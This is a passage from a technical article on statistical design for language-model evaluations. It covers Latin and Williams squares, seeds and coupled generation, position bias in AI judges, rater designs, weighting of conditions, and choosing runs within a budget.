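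The extra factor removes no variation but still uses up degrees of freedom. A 4 by 4 square for models, prompts and languages has 6 residual degrees of freedom. Adding four seeds leaves 3, and the half-width of the 95 percent interval for the gap between two models grows from 1.7 to 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single run. Dropping the seed column from the earlier 16-run plan with five factors would add 3 residual degrees of freedom.

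Repeats belong inside each cell instead. The tester runs every cell of the square $r$ times with different seeds and averages the results, which divides the sampling variance by $r$. Statisticians call seeds *nested* here, because each seed belongs to a single cell. With two repeats in each of 16 cells, the differences between repeats provide 16 degrees of freedom for estimating the sampling variance. The tester can then compare this estimate with the square's residual, as Doncaster and Davey did.

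Repeats are not always the best use of a budget. For a run with $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{n \times r},$$

where the first component comes from differences between questions and the second from the random choice of tokens. Repeats reduce only the second term, while new questions reduce both. Repeats are most useful when questions are scarce, as in agent benchmarks with 50 tasks, or when the tester wants to measure the noise.

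A seed makes a good block when it determines which questions the test includes, the order of the answer options or the choice of worked examples, because every model given that seed then faces the same test. A hard selection lowers every model's score, much as a hard prompt does. Testers should therefore record what each seed controls, and use separate seeds for the test materials and for the model's sampling.

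### What thirty repeats contribute

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated runs differ. It tested ten reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano and, separately, 12 models with one simple prompt. Both tests used six benchmarks and repeated every combination 30 times. Reasoning strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or searching through several partial solutions, are a kind of scaffold. Because the study varied strategies and models separately, its data cannot show whether a strategy suits one model better than another.

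The team then divided the variation in item scores into parts. Roughly three quarters of the variation had an identifiable source. The largest parts came from item difficulty and from the interactions of system (the strategy or the model) with benchmark and with item. The table lists the remaining parts.

| Source | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Number of tokens | 5.7% | 0.8% |
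| Residual | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The repeat effect and the residual both involve rerunning the same system, but the repeat effect covers only shifts that affect a whole run, so it can be near 1 percent while the residual is about 25 percent. The repeat effect would be large if everything went better in the seventh run than in the eighth. If a system gets one item right in the seventh run and wrong in the eighth, and does the reverse on another item, the run averages stay the same and the changes go into the residual.

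Even if whole runs never shifted, independent noise in each answer would produce some repeat effect. Its share would be about the residual share divided by one less than the number of items. For a benchmark with 25 to 50 items, that is roughly 0.5 to 1 percent, close to what Potatmitis and colleagues found. Their results are therefore compatible with seeds having no effect on a run as a whole, even within one system. The residual can also contain other things, such as noise from the model that graded one of the benchmarks.

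Noise in individual answers still matters when two systems are close. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77 percent of single-run comparisons, and the best model did so in 88 percent. If run scores vary normally and independently, averaging five runs would raise the first figure to about 95 percent, and averaging two would do the same for the second. Noise also varied nearly sevenfold between strategies on the team's measure, so some scaffolds may need more repeats than others.

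A fixed seed may not even reproduce one model's results. Most providers offer no control over the seed, or don't guarantee the same output after changes to their systems. Potatmitis and colleagues found that runs varied about as much at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most probable token, as at 0.7. They suggest that the variation may come from how providers group requests or other features of the infrastructure, along with randomness in the strategies themselves, but they did not test these explanations.

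### Making two models share their luck

Seeds can serve as blocks if the models use the same random numbers in the same way. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, call this *coupled generation*. At each step, the software gives every possible token $t$ a random number $u_t$ and picks the token with the largest value of

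$$\log p_t + u_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token. If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like but skewed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this rule picks each token with exactly its own probability. Coupled generation gives both models the same values of $u_t$. If the two models assign the same probabilities, they pick the same token. Two copies of one model would therefore give identical answers, while with separate random numbers they would sometimes differ by luck.

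For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the right one with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. With coupled generation, B is right whenever A is right, so their scores differ only 10 percent of the time and the variance is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The average difference is 0.1 in both cases, but the tester needs only a fifth as many repeats to estimate it equally well. In general, for a given question,

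$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \text{Var}_{\text{coupled}} + 2\,\text{Cov},$$

where Cov is the covariance between the two models' scores when they share random numbers. Coupling saves work whenever that covariance is positive.

In the team's experiments, sharing random numbers saved more samples when the models were more similar. Comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.2 3B on college computer science questions took 40 percent fewer samples for the same error. The saving reached 75 percent for very similar models but almost disappeared for very different ones, because their scores under shared random numbers were nearly uncorrelated. The method therefore suits a developer comparing two versions of one model, such as the original and a compressed copy.

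The method also requires that the models share the same vocabulary of tokens and that the tester has access to their probabilities. PyTorch, a widely used software library, already chooses tokens by a rule of this kind, so running two suitable models with the same seed can be enough. Outside testers of hosted models usually cannot do this. The benefit is also smaller for multiple-choice tests, because testers often have the model pick its most probable answer, which involves no random choice.

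Coupling leaves average score gaps unchanged, but it can change how often one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from six Llama models to 500 questions. The original Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-bit compressed copy tied for first when the models used separate random numbers. Coupled generation produced more ties between individual answers, and the original came first on its own. A tester who ranks models by win rate has to decide whether the comparison should include differences due to luck.

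Even for suitable models, a single Latin square cannot make full use of coupled generation, in which models share random numbers. Sharing them helps when two models answer the same question with the same prompt in the same language, but a Latin square runs only one model under each combination of prompt and language. Coupling works with a full factorial or any other plan that runs all the models under each condition it includes.

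## Where one rater or one context can take only one arrangement

Unlike a language model, a person can't solve a problem or transcribe a page a second time as if it were new. Studies with human participants are therefore still subject to the restriction that led farmers to use Latin squares. A smaller version of it applies to models, because a prompt can present a list, or two answers to compare, in only one order at a time.

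### People who can meet an item only once

Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023), in *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala*, tested software that turns scanned pages into editable text. Kwak'wala is an endangered language of the northwest coast of North America. They compared three ways of transcribing a page: typing it from scratch, correcting the output of a program called Ocular, and correcting that output after a second model had fixed some of the errors. Nobody could transcribe the same page in two ways, because the first attempt would have made the second easier.

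Nine people each transcribed the same nine pages. The team divided the people into three groups of three and the pages into three sets of three, then drew a separate 3 by 3 Latin square for each pairing of a group with a set. Each square had people as rows, pages as columns and methods as symbols, so everyone used each method on three pages. Transcribing a page took an estimated 61.7 minutes from scratch and 28.2 minutes when correcting a model's output. Correction took 31.7 minutes with the first model's output and 25.0 minutes with the second's.

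If some people find particular pages easy, using nine independent squares instead of one reduces the resulting error in the estimated difference between two methods to a third, on average.

All nine participants said they got faster with practice, but the analysis did not include task order. If everyone took the pages in the same order, practice would make the later pages look easier and would cancel from the comparison. It would not cancel fully if some people improved faster than others, or if correcting Ocular's output taught people the spelling system and so sped up their typing on the next page.

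Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, used a 4 by 4 Latin square so that no person saw a problem twice. They wanted to know whether people and models are worse at grading mathematical solutions than at producing them. The four tasks were solving a problem, grading a sound solution, grading a wrong one, and grading one that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The team divided 60 problems into four buckets and made four versions of the test, each pairing the tasks with the buckets differently. Across the versions, every task used every bucket, so a bucket of hard problems couldn't make one task look harder than another.

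The 195 participants solved 80.8 percent of their problems and correctly graded 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers. The nine AI models did not need such a square and did all four tasks on the same problems. Each model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, but their accuracy in grading the flawed solutions ranged from 25.2 to 83.4 percent.

### Carryover and the Williams square

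A *carryover effect* is the effect of one condition on results under later ones. A rater who has just read an excellent answer may be harsher on the next. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) shows how many such effects are possible. With two conditions and four periods, the gap between the conditions in each period may depend on all the earlier conditions, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different gaps. Experimenters therefore usually assume that only the condition just before matters.

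Suppose four raters each read one answer from each of four models, A to D. The table gives two possible sets of reading orders.

| Rater | Cyclic square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

Both are Latin squares, so each model appears once in every position. If raters become stricter as they tire, that affects all four models equally. But in the cyclic square, B comes directly after A three times and never after C or D. In the Williams square, each model comes directly after every other model exactly once.

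Suppose A's answers are so good that raters take 4 points off whatever they read next. With the cyclic square, B loses 4 points in three of its four readings, an average of 3, while C and D lose nothing, so B looks 3 points worse relative to C than it should. With the Williams square, B, C and D each lose 4 points once, an average of 1, so the gaps between them are correct.

Model A still looks 1 point too good, because it never follows itself. The tester can correct this by adding terms for the preceding model to the equation and fitting it by least squares, which uses 3 of the square's 6 residual degrees of freedom. Alternatively, each rater can read a second answer from the last model in the row. A then also follows itself once, so its carryover lowers all four averages equally, but each rater sees one model twice. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) uses the term *strongly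 balanced* for designs that let treatments follow themselves in this way.

In the first row of the Williams square, the steps from one letter to the next are 1, 2 and 3 places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after D. Each later row moves every letter in the row above forward by one place, so across the square each letter is followed exactly once by each of the others. In the cyclic square, every step is 1, so a letter is always followed by the same letter.

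This recipe works only for an even number of models. With $t$ models, the steps from 1 to $t-1$ add up to $t(t-1)/2$. When $t$ is odd, that sum is a multiple of $t$, so the row would end on the letter it began with. Williams showed that a pair of squares can balance an odd number of treatments, according to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017). Comparing three methods of transcription would therefore take all six possible orders, and the number of people would have to be a multiple of six. When $t$ is a prime or a power of a prime, $t-1$ squares can balance the effects of all earlier conditions, including the one immediately before. For four models, that takes 12 orders.

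All these designs balance which condition comes before which, but a simple carryover term assumes that A has the same effect on whichever condition follows it. *Optimal cross-over designs for full interaction models* (2014) argues that this assumption is often unrealistic and can bias the results. It also notes that someone who will use only one treatment needs to know how it performs when preceded by itself. An archivist who adopts the best transcription method will use it on every page, while the participants in the Kwak'wala study switched between methods.

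Carryover can also be unequal when there are only two orders. In the study by Sun and colleagues, half of the participants solved problems first and the other half graded first. Suppose solving first raised later grading accuracy by 4 points, and grading first had no effect on later solving. Half of the grading results would then be 4 points too high, and the measured gap between solving and grading would be 2 points too small. Using only what each participant did first would avoid this, but would discard much of the data and compare solving and grading across different people.

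### Order within a prompt and order between calls

In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. The prompt listed ten therapeutic approaches, such as cognitive-behavioural and narrative therapy, and the model chose one or more to write from. Models may choose items near the top of a list more often, so the team arranged the approaches in ten orders taken from a Williams square.

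Every model interpreted every case three times with each of the ten orders, which gave 450 runs per model and 7,200 planned responses in total. The square balanced only each approach's position in the list and which approach came directly before it. A cyclic square would have put the second approach right after the first in nine of the ten orders.

Because every model received the same orders, a difference between models can't come from one of them getting a more favourable order. The team measured how much each response differed from the other models' responses in the same run. The model's identity accounted for 47 percent of the variation and the case for 20 percent. The analysis had no term for order, so any effect of order is part of the remaining third, although the team could have used the three repeats to separate it.

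List order also complicated one of their comparisons. On a measure that counts near-identical texts as one, the 16 models together produced the equivalent of 1.69 different texts per case, compared with 1.43 for 16 responses from a single model. But the 16 models in a run shared one list order, while the single model's responses came from several orders. Some of the single model's variety may therefore be due to order, and the true gap could be larger than 0.26.

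Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. For each task, they tested both orders of the answers under each of two sets of instructions, a neutral one and a strict one that told the judge to choose an answer only if it was materially better. In their first test, they ran these combinations in a fixed sequence, so an earlier call or a gradual change in the service could in principle have affected the results.

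They repeated the test with a Williams design for the sequence of calls, which balanced when each type of call occurred and which type came before it. All 816 valid verdicts on identical answers and on pairs with a known better answer stayed the same, as we would expect from judges that keep no memory between calls and run at temperature 0. This suggests that balancing the sequence of separate calls is a low priority for such judges, although it could still matter for an agent that carries memory from one task to the next.

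Within a prompt, the tester can balance order exactly or shuffle it at random. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) compares Williams squares with random shuffling for lists given to AI judges. Suppose a judge scores 40 lists of four answers and adds 8 points to whichever answer comes first. With a Williams square, each model comes first exactly ten times, so the bonus doesn't affect the gap between any two models. With random shuffling, the count varies by about three, which adds an error of about 0.9 points to the gap. With 400 lists, the error falls to 0.3 points, so the square is most useful for small tests.

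### Position bias that varies

Showing each pair of answers in both orders makes sure that neither model benefits from being first more often. It doesn't undo the bias within each verdict. Suppose a judge picks an answer with probability

$$f(d + b) \text{ when it comes first and } f(d - b) \text{ when it comes second,} \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $d$ is the judge's preference for the content and $b$ is its preference for the first position. The table shows what happens to a model that would win 70 percent of comparisons if position had no effect.

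| Position bias $b$ | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| 2 | 95% | 24% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 10% | 54% |

The better model still wins more often, but its lead shrinks towards zero as the bias grows. If every judge compares every pair of models, the leads shrink in much the same way for all pairs. If different judges handle different pairs, a model whose judge is weakly biased will appear to have a bigger lead than an equally good model whose judge is strongly biased.

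Position bias differs greatly between judges. Usami and colleagues gave three models 60 pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. The answers in a pair met the same requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same position both times in 58 pairs, Qwen2.5 14B in 32 and Qwen2.5 32B in 5. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the two Qwen models picked the better answer in 100 and 94 percent of calls, but Llama did so in only 61 percent, which is the kind of shrinkage the table predicts. When the gap was five requirements, all three always picked the better answer.

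The bias can also change with the instructions. In a later test on 102 tasks, Qwen2.5 32B with neutral instructions picked the better answer in 87 percent of cases in one order and 78 percent in the other. With strict instructions, the figures were 46 and 72 percent, so the order that had given better results now gave worse ones. The averages over both orders, 82 and 59 percent, are correct but don't show this reversal. Another Qwen model showed no such detectable change. The researchers caution that carryover or changes in the service could also explain the Qwen2.5 32B result.

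Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured how much order bias depends on wording. A small model, Gemma 4-e4b, read two documents that recommended different words and had to choose one of the words. For each of 13 pairs of words, Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the word that each recommended, so that any general preference for one word cancelled out. The model favoured the first document on average in all ten versions of the text, but the strength of this bias, measured in the same way as $b$ above, ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Moving a document from second to first place multiplied the odds of the model choosing its word by between about 1.4 and 5.9, depending on the version.

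Even the strongest of these biases would only reduce a 70 percent win rate to 67 percent, so balancing would be good enough for most purposes. It would not be good enough with a judge like Llama 3.1 8B in the test above. The tester can tell which case applies by reporting the results for each order separately and counting how often a judge chooses the same position twice.

Answer length could cause a similar problem. If position bias is stronger for long answers, measured differences between models that write long answers will shrink more than those between concise models. The error could also favour one model. Suppose a judge gives model C's long answers 6 extra points for coming first and model A's short answers 2. Balancing the order still leaves C with an average bonus of 3 points and A with 1, which adds 2 points to C's lead. Usami and colleagues' main test compared only answers of similar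 length, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Should raters judge the same items?

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) fully crossed raters with models and questions. Each of 47 raters scored ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert-written reference answers, for a total of 29,140 ratings. A rater can read all ten answers to a question, but only in one order, so the team used a Latin square only for the order of presentation. The raters had earlier collected the answers themselves from the models' public websites. The rating sheets hid the models' names, but some raters may have remembered which model wrote which answer. Raters also received different answers, which may account for part of the difference between their scores.

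Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, recommend a *nested* design for comparing systems, in which each rater has their own documents and judges every system's summary of them. In a *crossed* design, several raters judge the same documents. Steen and Markert found that nested designs detected differences between systems more often than crossed designs with the same total number of judgements.

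The reason is that nesting covers more documents. With $R$ raters, $D$ documents and $N$ judgements per system, the variance of the gap between two systems is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{document}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{N}\right).$$

Adding a second rater to the same document leaves $D$ unchanged, while adding a new document increases it. The table assumes 300 judgements per system and components of 25, 100 and 300 on a 100-point scale.

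| Raters | Standard error, 100 documents with three raters each | Standard error, 300 documents with one rater each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Nesting helps at every size, but in this example the number of raters matters more. With only three, one person's preference for a particular system strongly affects the result, however many documents they read. Steen and Markert also simulated equally good systems with three raters who each judged all 100 documents. Standard tests that ignored these preferences found a significant difference about 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 60 raters, the figure was about 8 percent.

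The advice to nest applies when new documents are easy to obtain and the goal is to compare systems on average. Crossed designs are better for scoring individual documents, and they are necessary for measuring how much raters agree on the same text. Nesting also offers little when the supply of items is fixed, as with an agent benchmark of 50 tasks.

The study by Aledhari and colleagues falls between these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers differed from the references by an average of 47.0 percent on their scale, with a 95 percent interval from 42.7 to 51.4. That interval is wide for 2,914 ratings because there were only 62 questions, and scores varied between them with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. More raters would hardly narrow it. Ten times as many questions, with about five raters on each, could narrow it by up to a factor of three, but experts would have had to write and review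 over 500 more reference answers.

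## Whether an average over conditions is the right target

A balanced design gives every prompt, language and scaffold equal weight. If the gap between two models is the same under every condition, the weights don't affect the average gap. But when the better model depends on the condition, changing the weights can change which model has the higher average.

Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points in English and trails by 4 in each of two other languages. The table shows A's average lead under different language weights, assuming no random noise.

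| Weights | A's average lead |
|---|---|
| One third for each language | −0.67 |
| 40% for English, 30% for each of the others | 0 |
| 80% for English, 10% for each of the others | +4.0 |
| 25% each for British English, American English and the two others | +1.0 |

Both −0.67 and +4 are valid averages. The first uses equal weights, which suit someone who thinks the three languages matter equally. The second uses weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, which suit a service that gets 80 percent of its requests in English. The last row assumes that A leads by 6 points in both kinds of English. It shows that an equally weighted average depends on how the tester divides up the conditions. A set of four prompts that included three near-copies of one template would have the same problem.

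Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, let the weights vary smoothly between these two positions. A language $l$ with $n_l$ speakers gets the weight

$$\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}},$$

so $\tau = 0$ treats all languages equally and $\tau = 1$ treats all speakers equally. If the numbers of speakers in the example are in the ratio 80 to 10 to 10, A leads by 1.9 points at $\tau = 0.5$, and the models tie at about 0.14. B is the better choice only for someone who wants nearly equal weights. In Blasi and colleagues' own data, the choice of $\tau$ changed which languages most needed better technology, from Mandarin and Hindi when speakers counted equally to small languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri when languages did.

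### Neyman's field and Cox's objection

Neyman defended the average in 1935, during his dispute with Fisher over the validity of the Latin-square test. He said that what mattered to agriculture was how much each variety would yield on a larger field, not whether two varieties reacted "a little differently" to local differences in the soil. A farmer usually sows one variety over the whole field and harvests the total, so if the plots are the same size, it is right to weight them equally. Prompts and languages have no area, so an AI tester needs another basis for weighting them.

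David Cox objected in 1958, in a passage that Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, that the average effect might not be much help when a treatment's effect varies substantially from unit to unit. Experimenters will understand the situation very incompletely until they discover why the effect varies, he wrote, and extending the conclusions to other units will be "hazardous". He wanted them to plan their trials so that they could detect and explain the variation. In the example, A might trail in the other two languages only because the test software can't read its answers there. The tester should then fix the software instead of averaging over the fault.

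Suppose the gaps of 6, −4 and −4 points each have a standard error of 1 point from the choice of questions. A's average lead across these three languages is then −0.67 ± 1.1 points. If the three are a random sample of many languages, the 95 percent interval for the average over all of them is much wider, at −0.67 ± 14.3 points, because the gaps vary so much between languages. Yates thought it pointless to test whether the average over all the languages is exactly zero, since it almost never will be when there are interactions, but he accepted confidence limits for it.

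Kempthorne suggested in 1952 that Neyman and Fisher had different kinds of research in mind. Neyman's hypothesis of equal averages suited technological experiments on a particular batch of material that somebody was going to use. Fisher's hypothesis of no effect on any plot suited more fundamental research into where treatments differ and why.

Even for practical decisions, the average is enough only if one model has to serve every condition. Suppose the service with 80 percent English requests can send those to A and the rest to B. It will then score 0.8 points higher than with A alone and 4.8 points higher than with B alone. To see this, its operators need to know the gap between A and B in each language.

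Cox returned to the subject half a century later in *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007), which distinguishes *intrinsic* factors, which describe the individuals in a study, from *nonspecific* ones, which group them in ways that are of no interest in themselves. Sex is intrinsic in most medical studies, and the hospital where a patient was treated is often nonspecific. In one study, men who drank at least six cups of coffee a week had about a third of the Parkinson's disease risk of men who drank none, while women showed no detectable difference. Berrington de González and Cox think an average over both sexes would be meaningless here.

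For nonspecific factors, they advise looking for an explanation first. If none turns up, the researcher can treat the variation as random, which widens the margin of error and usually moves the weights towards equality. With only a few levels, they prefer to list the results separately or check how much the conclusion depends on the estimated variation. In an AI test, the user's language is more like an intrinsic factor and template wording is more like a nonspecific one, so equal weights are easier to defend for prompts than for languages.

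### Marginality

The *principle of marginality* is a stricter version of Cox's objection. Under this principle, an equation with an interaction should also include the main effects of the factors involved, and nobody should test whether those main effects are zero while the interaction is present. Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, called a main effect *marginal* to the interaction because it is a comparison of averages from the same two-way table. He argued that equations with an interaction but no main effect are "of no practical interest".

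In the language example, the average lead is zero only when English has a weight of exactly 40 percent. Whether the main effect is zero therefore depends as much on the weights as on the models.

In unbalanced data, the sum of squares for a factor depends on which other terms it is adjusted for. In the discussion of Nelder's paper, Aitkin described a survey that researchers had analysed by sex and religion with four computer programs. The sum of squares for sex was 43.58 with no adjustment for religion, 28.71 after adjusting for religion, and 11.17 after also adjusting for the interaction. Balance removes these differences because the order of fitting no longer matters, but Nelder pointed out that statisticians still disagreed about how to interpret the results.

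Bailey quotes Kempthorne's blunter remark from 1975 that to test a main effect when the factors interact, "without additional input, is an exercise in fatuity". A stated set of weights is one kind of additional input, and the remark is about testing an effect rather than estimating its size. A buyer can therefore sensibly ask how large the average gap between models is, weighted by their own traffic.

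George Box disagreed with Cox in 1984 about whether marginality is a general principle. According to Sabbaghi and Rubin, he thought it depended on the context. A hypothetical example supports his view. Suppose two companies each build a scaffold for their own model, and both models score 80 with their own company's scaffold and 60 with the other. Each model averages 70 and so does each scaffold, so both main effects are zero, but matching the model to the scaffold adds 20 points. An equation with only an interaction describes these results well.

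Box also saw interactions as opportunities for improvement. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes an experiment on ball bearings in which increasing two factors together made the bearings last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box suspected they had missed the improvement because engineers changed one factor at a time. Reporting only main effects would also have obscured it.

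### Four estimands

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate. Data from *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) show how much the choice of estimand can matter. The paper tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. One of these methods, the standard prompt from the widely used evaluation framework HELM, didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table compares two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The weights in the second row are invented.

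| Estimand | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average over the five methods | +2.0 |
| Use-weighted average, with 80% standard prompts and 20% that ask for step-by-step reasoning | +0.1 |
| Difference with the standard prompt | −0.8 |
| Difference with each model's own best method | +2.2 |

Each model's score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain these leads. The change was much larger on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. o3 Mini led by 13 points with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 0.6 points when each model used its best method.

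The equal-weight average suits a developer releasing a general-purpose model without knowing how customers will word their requests. *State of What Art?* (2024), which tested models on many paraphrases of the same instructions, recommends it for this purpose. A Latin square or orthogonal array can estimate it with few runs if interactions between the nuisance factors are small. A full factorial doesn't require that assumption but needs more runs. However, the average doesn't show how much scores vary. On a rhyming task, two older models, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, tied for first place at 0.74 on their best prompts but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all the prompts.

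Most buyers who must choose one model for all their traffic want the use-weighted average. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers can calculate this average from a balanced test by reweighting the questions. Each question's weight is its category's share of expected use divided by its share of the test. If a test has equal numbers of questions in three languages, and English accounts for 80 percent of expected use and the other two for 10 percent each, an English question gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.333 = 2.4 and the others get 0.3.

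With 500 questions per language, reweighting the average with these weights roughly doubles its variance. Dividing the same 1,500 questions into 1,200, 150 and 150 avoids this increase, but leaves few questions for measuring the gap in the smaller languages. Reweighting also assumes that the test's questions in each language resemble the ones users will ask.

Reweighting doesn't work with a single Latin square. In the first example of a square, which had no interactions, model C's true lead over A was 8 points in every language, so the weights should make no difference. But giving the first language 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each produces a lead of

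$$(0.8 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 74 + 0.1 \times 63) - (0.8 \times 65 + 0.1 \times 72 + 0.1 \times 61) = 16.4.$$

C had the easiest prompt in the first language and A had the hardest, so the prompt effects do not cancel under unequal weights. The tester could subtract the estimated prompt effects first, but the additive equation then gives the same gap in every language, even if the true gap varies. A use-weighted comparison needs both models to be tested on the same prompts within each language.

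Measuring the gap in each language separately takes more graded answers. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number that experts must grade by giving them a random subset, while a cheap signal, such as a language model's score, covers all the answers. If the subset scores unusually high on the cheap signal, the method adjusts the expert average to allow for this. The correction uses only the difference in that signal between the subset and the full set, so a language model that is too generous throughout doesn't bias the result. For single models on eight benchmarks, this was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as using expert grades alone. They also derive versions for gaps between models and for use-weighted scores, but didn't test those on data.

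A use-weighted average can hide serious failures in a language with few users, and it goes out of date when the traffic changes. It also leaves out price. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4-26B-A4B with a plain prompt had the highest weighted score, 0.776, but a much cheaper model came close. The researchers therefore call Gemma the leader under the stated weights but do not conclude that it is the best model to deploy.

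**The difference in one declared standard set-up** suits a developer who tracks successive versions of a model, a regulator who needs a procedure that companies can't dispute afterwards, or a buyer who will use exactly that set-up. Both models answer the same questions under one condition, and the whole budget goes to questions and repeats. Nobody has to choose weights, and other laboratories can repeat the test.

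But a comparison under one standard set-up includes the whole interaction between the models and that set-up. o3 Mini was the only one of Aali and colleagues' six models built to reason before answering, so a prompt with no instruction to reason probably put the others at a disadvantage. Moving from the standard prompt to the best method raised average scores by 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B but only 2.3 for o3 Mini, and the ranking of models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Developers can also tune their models to a known standard set-up.

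**The difference with each model in its own best set-up** suits a company that is building one application and can choose a prompt for whichever model it buys. *State of What Art?* recommends the best-prompt score for this case. The tester chooses each model's set-up on one set of questions and then compares the models on new ones, because the winning set-up will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it. If five set-ups were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be 1.2 points too high on average.

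A small balanced plan can help narrow the search, but interactions can lead to the wrong combination. Both models also need similar search effort, or the result will partly measure the difference in effort. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison lacks this balance, since only GPT-6.2 Astra has a published score with its own company's adapter.

A regulator checking for dangerous capability has the strongest reason to look at a model's score in its best set-up. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 60 percent of the time with one scaffold out of 20 and never with the others. Its equal-weight average is 3 percent, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the scaffold that works. The regulator will care most about the model's own score, and the gap to older models shows how much the new one adds to what people can already do. A best-case score doesn't show how rare the successful set-up is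 or how the model behaves in ordinary use. It is also only a lower limit on what the model can do, because a better scaffold may turn up after the test.

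## Choosing a design for a budget and checking whether the balance held

Once a tester has settled on an estimand, the remaining choice is which runs to pay for. Suppose the target is the equal-weight average gap between models, in a test with four models, four prompts, four languages and four scaffolds. The nuisance factors form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions, so the full factorial takes 256 runs. At $140 a run, the median cost of GAIA in Ndzomga's figures, that comes to $35,840. There are three cheaper plans:

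- A *16-run array* of strength 2 costs $2,240. It tests each model under four conditions, and no two models share a condition.
- A *strength-3 array* takes 64 runs and costs $8,960. It tests each model under 16 conditions, again with none shared.
- A *crossed plan* also takes 64 runs. The tester picks 16 balanced conditions using a Latin square, with prompts as rows, languages as columns and scaffolds as symbols, and runs all four models under each of them.

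The table shows which interactions can bias the average gap between two models.

| Interaction | 16-run array | Strength-3 array | Crossed plan | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one nuisance factor | No | No | No | No |
| Two nuisance factors | Yes | No | No | No |
| All three nuisance factors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model with two nuisance factors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model with all three nuisance factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

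The crossed plan protects the estimated gap between models better than the strength-3 array with the same number of runs, even though the plan's strength is only 2. Strength measures balance across all factors equally, but the tester cares mainly about one of them, the model.

For example, suppose scaffold 2 fails to parse the answers to prompt 3 in language 4, which lowers every model's score by 32 points under that condition. The strength-3 array runs only one model there, so that model's mean over 16 runs falls by 2 points relative to the other three. If the 16-run array includes the condition, the mean of the one model run under it falls by 8 points. In the crossed plan, either all four models lose 2 points or none does, so the differences between models stay correct.

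### The same 16 conditions for every model

Under any one condition $c$, the difference between models $k$ and $l$ is

$$y_{ck} - y_{cl} = (\tau_k - \tau_l) + (\text{interactions of } k \text{ with } c) - (\text{interactions of } l \text{ with } c) + \text{noise}.$$

The effects of prompt, language and scaffold, and all the interactions among them, cancel in the differences because they were the same for both models. The 16 differences also form a Latin square. For example, the average of the four differences for prompt 3 estimates the gap between the models on that prompt, balanced over languages and scaffolds. The tester can therefore measure how well each model suits each prompt, language and scaffold.

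| Source | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Models | 3 |
| Conditions | 15 |
| Model by prompt | 9 |
| Model by language | 9 |
| Model by scaffold | 9 |
| Residual | 18 |
| Total | 63 |

The strength-3 array cannot match this without further assumptions. Estimating all the main effects and two-factor interactions takes 12 + 54 = 66 degrees of freedom, and 64 runs provide only 63.

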